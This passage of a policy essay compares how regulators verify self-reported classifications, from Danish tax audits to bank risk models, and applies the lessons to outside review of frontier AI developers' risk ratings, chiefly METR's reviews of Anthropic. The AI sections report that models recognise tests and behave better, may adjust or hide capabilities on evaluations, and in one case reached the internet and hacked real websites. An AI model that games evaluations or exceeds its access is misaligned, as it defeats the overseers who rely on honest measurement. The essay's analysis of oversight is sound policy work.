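An authority can also check a declaration against data that the company or person did not supply. Kleven and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment with the Danish tax authority (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011). Danish employers, banks and pension funds report most people's income directly to the authority. People declare other income, such as earnings from self-employment, themselves.

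Researchers selected more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the others alone. The audited taxpayers had concealed well under 1% of the income that a third party had reported, but around 40% of the income that no third party had reported. Because third parties reported most income, the overall rate of evasion was only about 2%.

The next year, the authority sent letters to some of the employees in both groups, warning them either that they would be audited or that they had a 50% chance of being audited. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of the income that no third party reported. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties did report, since there was almost no evasion on it.

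The experiment randomised the audits and the letters, but not who reported the income. People with cash earnings may differ from salaried employees. Auditors are also less likely to find hidden cash, so the true gap could be even wider. Still, the source of the information predicted evasion much better than personal traits such as age and sex. The finding also fits the 1984 American study, in which misclassified workers declared much more of their pay when employers had reported it.

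A low audit rate matters less when the authority has independent data. A state that audits 2% of employers will miss most violations if auditors have to find them on site. If a computer compares every return with a second record, it finds almost every mismatch, and the authority can save its audits for the cases that need judgement. The method fails when whoever supplies the second record benefits from the same falsehood. A worker and an employer who both save tax can agree on what to report, though this is riskier in a large company, where many people see the records and any of them could complain.

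American insurers check payrolls for a similar reason. Workers' compensation premiums depend on how much an employer pays its staff and how dangerous their jobs are. Suppose insurance costs $20 per $100 of pay for a roofer and 20 cents for an office clerk. An employer that pays a roofer $50,000 owes $10,000, but only $100 if it reports the roofer as a clerk, and nothing if it passes the roofer off as an independent contractor with his own insurance. After the policy year ends, the insurer can compare the employer's figures with its tax forms and payroll records and ask for proof that contractors were insured.

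The employer chooses the insurer, just as a manufacturer chooses a notified body, but the insurer loses money when it accepts a false label, because it collects too little premium and may still have to pay for an injury. It therefore has a financial reason to check the label, which a certifier with a fixed fee lacks. No measurements of the effect are as good as the Danish ones, and the audits have not stopped misclassification, since avoiding this insurance was the leading motive for it in the Planmatics study. An employer that buys no policy escapes the audit, and an insurer eager for customers might overlook small discrepancies.

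### Asking companies to explain a milder class in public

Publishing classifications without the reasons for them can achieve little. In the EU's inventory of chemical hazards, anyone could see that suppliers disagreed about a substance, but not which of them had a good reason for choosing the milder class.

In 2024, the EU added a duty to explain such differences, which in principle makes checking much easier. If a company explains that its product lacks a harmful impurity, an inspector can ask for one laboratory result instead of reviewing the whole classification. Companies must now also update their entries within six months of deciding to change a classification.

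The EU has postponed some other parts of the revision, mainly rules on labels and advertising, until 2028. The duty to give reasons is too new for anyone to have measured whether companies moved to the right class. It also applies only when suppliers disagree, so if they all choose the same class and it is too mild, none has to explain anything. A supplier that wants to avoid explaining its milder class could also try to persuade a stricter competitor to change its entry.

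### The designs compared

Only the Gujarat audits combined a randomised comparison of designs with an independent measure of the truth. The evidence for the other designs varies widely in strength.

| Design | Evidence | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays the checker, under closer supervision | PIP, the fake hip and the later EU reforms | Fewer certifiers; change in wrong approvals unknown | Certifiers still compete for clients, and new certificates came late |
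| Random assignment, central payment and rechecks | Randomised experiment with 473 plants | False compliance reports fell by about 80%; the dirtiest plants polluted less | Measured for two years; Gujarat had not introduced the rechecks by 2019 |
| Extra inspections at random | Randomised experiment and a model | Compliance rose slightly | Most visits miss the worst violators |
| Client decides instead of contractor | UK tax and payroll figures before and after 2017 | At least 50,000 more people on payrolls; about £250 million in extra tax in the first year | Clients have reason to be too strict, and workers have no independent appeal |
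| Presumption of the stricter category | ABC test in US states; Spain's law on couriers | No measured fall in misclassification | Does not increase checks; companies seek exemptions |
| Reports from a third party | Danish audits of a random half of over 40,000 taxpayers | Well under 1% of reported income concealed, against about 40% of other income | Needs a second record from someone who does not share the gain |
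| Insurers' payroll audits | Insurers' financial incentives | Not well measured | Employers can buy no policy or look for a lenient insurer |
| Public register with reasons | EU chemical law since 2024 | Not yet known | No explanation needed if every supplier makes the same error |

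## How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

Inspectors in the older regimes have too many cases but fairly good ways to establish the facts. For example, an engineer with a probe can show that a factory's soot reading was false. By contrast, outsiders could review every major frontier AI model, but they often could not prove that a model's rating was wrong.

### Few enough models to review them all

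Public releases give a rough idea of how many models reviewers would face. In 2026 Anthropic released at least six major versions of Claude (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5), OpenAI at least three models (GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra) and Google at least two (the updated Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro). This count of 11 excludes smaller models and variants. Suppose that the three companies' full total is 22 a year, that seven other developers release four each, and that all ten developers together build ten more for internal use only. Reviewers would then have 60 models a year to review. By comparison, ECHA checked about 1,200 chemical registrations in 2025, less than 2% of the total.

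METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent about three weeks on one review of an Anthropic risk report in early 2026 and about seven weeks on another. If four people spent five weeks on each of the 60 models, they would need 1,200 person-weeks a year, or about 26 full-time staff. A deeper study, with six people spending three months on each model, would take 90 staff. A regulator could employ that many people, but the field is small. METR has only about 35 employees, according to Gyges (2026), whose essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* concludes that it is not.

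Reviewing every model would raise *p*, the chance of a check, to 100%. Deterrence would then depend on *q*, the chance that the check overturns a wrong rating. In the earlier example of a developer with $50 billion in turnover, a fine of $1.5 billion would be enough to deter a wrong rating if reviewers overturned more than about 26% of them, but reviewers may not reach that rate.

### Why a wrong rating is hard to prove

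There is no agreed unit for measuring what a model can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it about half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a rule set its threshold at 24 hours, the model could belong in either tier, because the interval includes values above and below the threshold.

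The range is wide partly because models have outgrown the tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, and that even an enlarged set was nearly too easy by early 2026. METR had also run a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up programmers, but some programmers declined to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to make that work faster. The raw data therefore probably understated the speedup, although nobody meant to mislead. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

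A score also depends on how much the tester spends on elicitation. One test behind Anthropic's biological-risk rating of Mythos 5.1 involved designing RNA sequences. The model could use a million tokens (the units of text it processes), which cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices. The human participants had two to three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars at a specialist's pay. A larger budget might have raised the model's score. Reviewers with access to a model can rerun such a test and prove a rating too low by getting a better result. Getting the same result would not confirm the rating, because someone else might still do better.

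METR writes that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and behave better as a result, and that capable ones may also adjust their scores on other evaluations. Factories can also clean up for an inspector, but the engineers in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced. It is harder to test a model unannounced, because it may recognise a test from its content. METR is considering more realistic simulations, though it does not know whether they are feasible. It is also considering ways to detect from a model's reasoning or internal activity that the model suspects a test. If a model hides an ability, its developer may place it in too low a tier even after testing it in good faith.

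An AI model can also cause harm before it is released, whereas a medical device has to reach a patient before it can hurt one. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing a model it never planned to release. A check scheduled for release would never cover an internal-only model such as Model 2, which Anthropic described in its August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks Model 2 was probably the best model in the world at the time.

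Reviewers also need confidential access. A labour inspector can learn a good deal from reading payroll records and talking to workers. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators of an incident like the Hugging Face one would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Banks that rate their own loans

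The closest precedent for letting a company's own model determine its regulatory burden is in banking. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses but is expensive. Under the international Basel rules, the basic minimum is 8% of the loan multiplied by a risk weight. A €1 billion loan with a standard weight of 100% therefore requires €80 million of capital. Since 2007, German banks have been allowed to use weights from their own models instead, if their supervisor approves the model. If a bank's model gives the same loan a weight of 40%, the requirement falls to €32 million.

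Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used loan-level data from Germany to examine what banks did with this freedom. Banks moved their loans from standard weights to their own models in stages, so the same bank had loans under both systems at once. Many companies also borrowed from several banks. The researchers could therefore compare loans from the same bank, or to the same company, under the two sets of rules.

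One study found that banks systematically under-reported risk. In its 2016 working-paper version, the default rates predicted by the banks' own models were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Loans made under these models defaulted more often than loans under the standard weights, yet had lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk when they set the rates.

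Honest error could explain part of the gap. The models were new, and the financial crisis began soon after banks started using them, so forecasts based on calmer years would have been too optimistic. But that would not explain the higher interest rates, or why banks with more to gain under-reported more. Supervisors had approved these models, so approving a company's method does not ensure that the company reports its results honestly.

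The interest rates suggest a similar check for AI developers. An inspector could compare what a company writes in its safety report with what it tells investors, forecasts internally or charges for access. A developer that called a model too weak for the stricter tier, but budgeted for it to replace researchers, would need to explain the inconsistency.

A full review of frontier models would resemble the European Central Bank's Targeted Review of Internal Models, which ended in 2021 and included 200 investigations at 65 banks. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (their loans and other assets multiplied by the risk weights) by about €275 billion, or 12%. The change would likely have been smaller if the banks had overstated risk as often as they understated it, although supervisors probably looked harder for understated risk.

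Regulators also limited how much capital a bank could save by using its own model. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, agreed that a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The EU's schedule raises this floor from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. If the €1 billion loan were the bank's only business, the full floor would raise its minimum capital from €32 million to €58 million, reducing the saving from using its model from €48 million to €22 million. The floor reduces C, the gain from a lower rating, without anyone having to prove that the model is wrong. However, it also makes a bank whose loans really are safe hold capital it does not need.

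The equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards, such as secure storage of model weights and monitoring of internal use, for every model above a threshold on some outside measure, whatever tier its developer assigned. Training compute is the obvious measure, but Anthropic's disclosure showed how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date. Tests that an outside body kept secret and renewed would probably track the risk more closely.

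Unlike AI reviewers, bank supervisors see enough failures to test a forecast. If a bank predicts that 1% of 10,000 loans will default and 2% do, supervisors see 200 defaults instead of 100, far more than chance would produce if the loans fail independently. Suppose AI developers put each model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1%. With 60 models a year, the probability of a year without a catastrophe would be 55%, compared with 94% if the developers were right. Several years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the ratings were accurate.

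### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public evidence of what outsiders can do under these conditions. In a pilot in October 2025, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The terms varied considerably in 2026:

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one point |
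| May: automated research by Opus 4.6 | A private supplement on the evidence and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| 20 October: misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| 5 November: automated research | A private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence from a companion assessment |

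METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) directly examined a tier decision, Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research. The review explains that the model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero.

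Three employees initially answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said the others had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR saw no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. If employees misread the question in both directions, following up on only the high answers corrects only the mistakes that favour the stricter tier. The survey was also titled as one about that tier, and one of its headings referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

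METR judged the evidence in the risk report inadequate and wrote that, on that evidence alone, it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted that the risk was very low based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating research. Reviewers would not have had those months of use before a release, and an honest review might then have ended without a verdict.

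METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) had a similar outcome. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it doubted that Anthropic's tests would expose dangerous goals in a model that recognised the tests as artificial. Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks. This error was on the side of caution, but outsiders would not have found it in the public report. After seeing METR's draft, Anthropic revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

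METR had less to work with in the review published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. By then, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving another METR team employee-like access. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

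METR came closer to contradicting a rating when it had deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was published 113 days after 15 July, four times as long as OpenAI took from its first announcement about Astra to the release.

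The dispute is about how much progress has sped up. Under Anthropic's policy, a model meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the interval extends well to both sides of it.

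That week, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

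METR accepted in March, May and November that the overall risk was low. Its criticisms show that it didn't approve everything automatically, but its conclusions could still be wrong. In Gujarat, engineers repeated the auditors' readings, but nobody has repeated METR's work with the same access.

### What governments can check

The EU's AI Office can require developers to provide the information and access that METR has to negotiate for. For general-purpose models, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer that refuses access. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to send the Office a risk report on each of their most capable models when they put it on the market. The Office should therefore have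 a nearly complete list of the models these companies release, but it is less clear how far the rules apply to models that a company only uses internally.

The Office may be limited more by staffing than by its legal powers. In 2025 the European Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, who also write guidance, promote AI research and coordinate national authorities. Since the July amendment, they have also had many AI systems to supervise. If a fifth of them reviewed models, the Office would have about 25 reviewers, roughly the number needed for the lighter version of 60 reviews a year. The Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it uses them.

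Testing by other governments has depended largely on invitations. In its first announcement about Astra, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. It did not name them, describe the access they would get or commit to publishing their findings. These tests may well have improved Astra's safeguards. But OpenAI was already leaning towards the top tier. A company that gives its model a doubtful low rating has more need of a second opinion on the rating, but little reason to invite one.

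### Adapting the designs that worked

Regulators could adapt Gujarat's combination of assigned auditors, pooled fees and repeat readings. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign one of several approved teams to each model. At present the developer chooses the team. Anthropic, for example, works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not.

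Assignment would protect reviewers less than it protected Gujarat's auditors, because there are so few reviewers. If five teams shared the work and a developer released six models a year, each team would see that developer about once a year and would have reason to stay on good terms, so repeat tests would matter more. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, a second team would retest 12 of the 60 models. Two honest teams might get different scores because they used different tools, and the higher score would usually be closer to the truth. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would oversee auditors and have the power to revoke their accreditation. That body could also organise the retests.

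One reviewer can already cover several companies. In February and March 2026, METR examined the risks from internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reports in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies allowed more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier work of this kind. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessments of this risk.

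OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes assumed that their own models belong in the higher tier. A rule requiring developers to assume this unless they can rule out the danger would have to define "rule out". If "unlikely" means a chance below 50% in a survey like the one of Anthropic's staff, a developer can rule out a danger that it considers almost as likely as not. METR suggested adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. The developer would also have to commit to its tests and their budgets before seeing the results.

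The Danish tax experiment showed that people conceal little when a third party has already reported the same facts. For AI developers, the third parties could be the cloud companies and chip owners that supply their computing power. These suppliers' records could show how much computing power went into training and how little into safety tests. However, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so some suppliers would gain from the same false figure as the developer. Reports from customers and victims of attacks are more independent but arrive late.

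Outsiders could create some of the missing data. METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve a model, so that models could not do well on them through practice. A private set held by an outside body would be even harder to train for. With independent records, outsiders would also catch what a company overlooks. Mowshowitz points out that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

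EU chemical law now requires a supplier to explain why it chose a milder class than its competitors did. A frontier developer could similarly publish its reasons for every rating below the top tier, including the tests it ran, the budget for each and any result that suggested a higher tier. It would also have to explain doubtful ratings of internal models.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives a further argument for publication. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, so Cotra considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. An accountant can apply known rules in private, but experts who still disagree about the method need to see each other's evidence. If she is right, assigned reviewers would do better with narrow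 questions, such as whether a hacking test had a fair budget, than with whether a model is safe.

### Cost, secrecy, caution and capture

Companies can easily afford the reviewers. The 90 people needed for deep reviews would cost $36 million a year at $400,000 each, which Anthropic earned in less than five hours in the third quarter of 2026. Delay could cost much more, up to $385 million for two weeks in the earlier example. Reviewers could start during training, as METR's embedded team can. A developer that already had the stricter tier's safeguards in place could also release the model under them while it waited for permission to relax them. A company that had not built those safeguards would still face high costs.

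Secrecy is a harder problem because details of how a model works could help thieves and competitors, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate. METR found the five in the March report reasonable and thought they hardly affected the public's understanding. The November redactions removed most of what mattered. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full findings, by subpoena if necessary. Either route would let somebody with authority test the conclusion, though other researchers still could not check the method.

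A presumption would also put many harmless models in the stricter tier. Suppose that six of 60 models a year are dangerous, and that developers cannot rule out danger for 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones. About 22 models would land in the stricter tier, and roughly three-quarters of them would be harmless. If only models proven dangerous moved up, and tests could prove the danger in half of the dangerous models, three dangerous models a year would stay in the lower tier. Which outcome is worse depends on what the safeguards cost and how bad the harm could be.

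Too many false alarms could also weaken the rule. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He notes that Anthropic has already narrowed its definition for new biological weapons to models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Letting companies appeal quickly to an independent body would be a better remedy, and one that British contractors never had. Ratings could also expire after a few months, so that a model did not keep heavy safeguards after better evidence showed it didn't need them.

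Gyges argues that reviewers are already captured. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have real power, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, though he admits he cannot prove that anyone intended the money for METR.

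These ties are a good reason not to rely on one reviewer that the company selects. They are weaker evidence that METR has been lenient, since it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned its position on a threshold in November. Government reviewers would have firmer legal protection, but that alone would not be enough. The German banks under-reported their risks with models that official supervisors had approved, and those supervisors could at least count defaulted loans.
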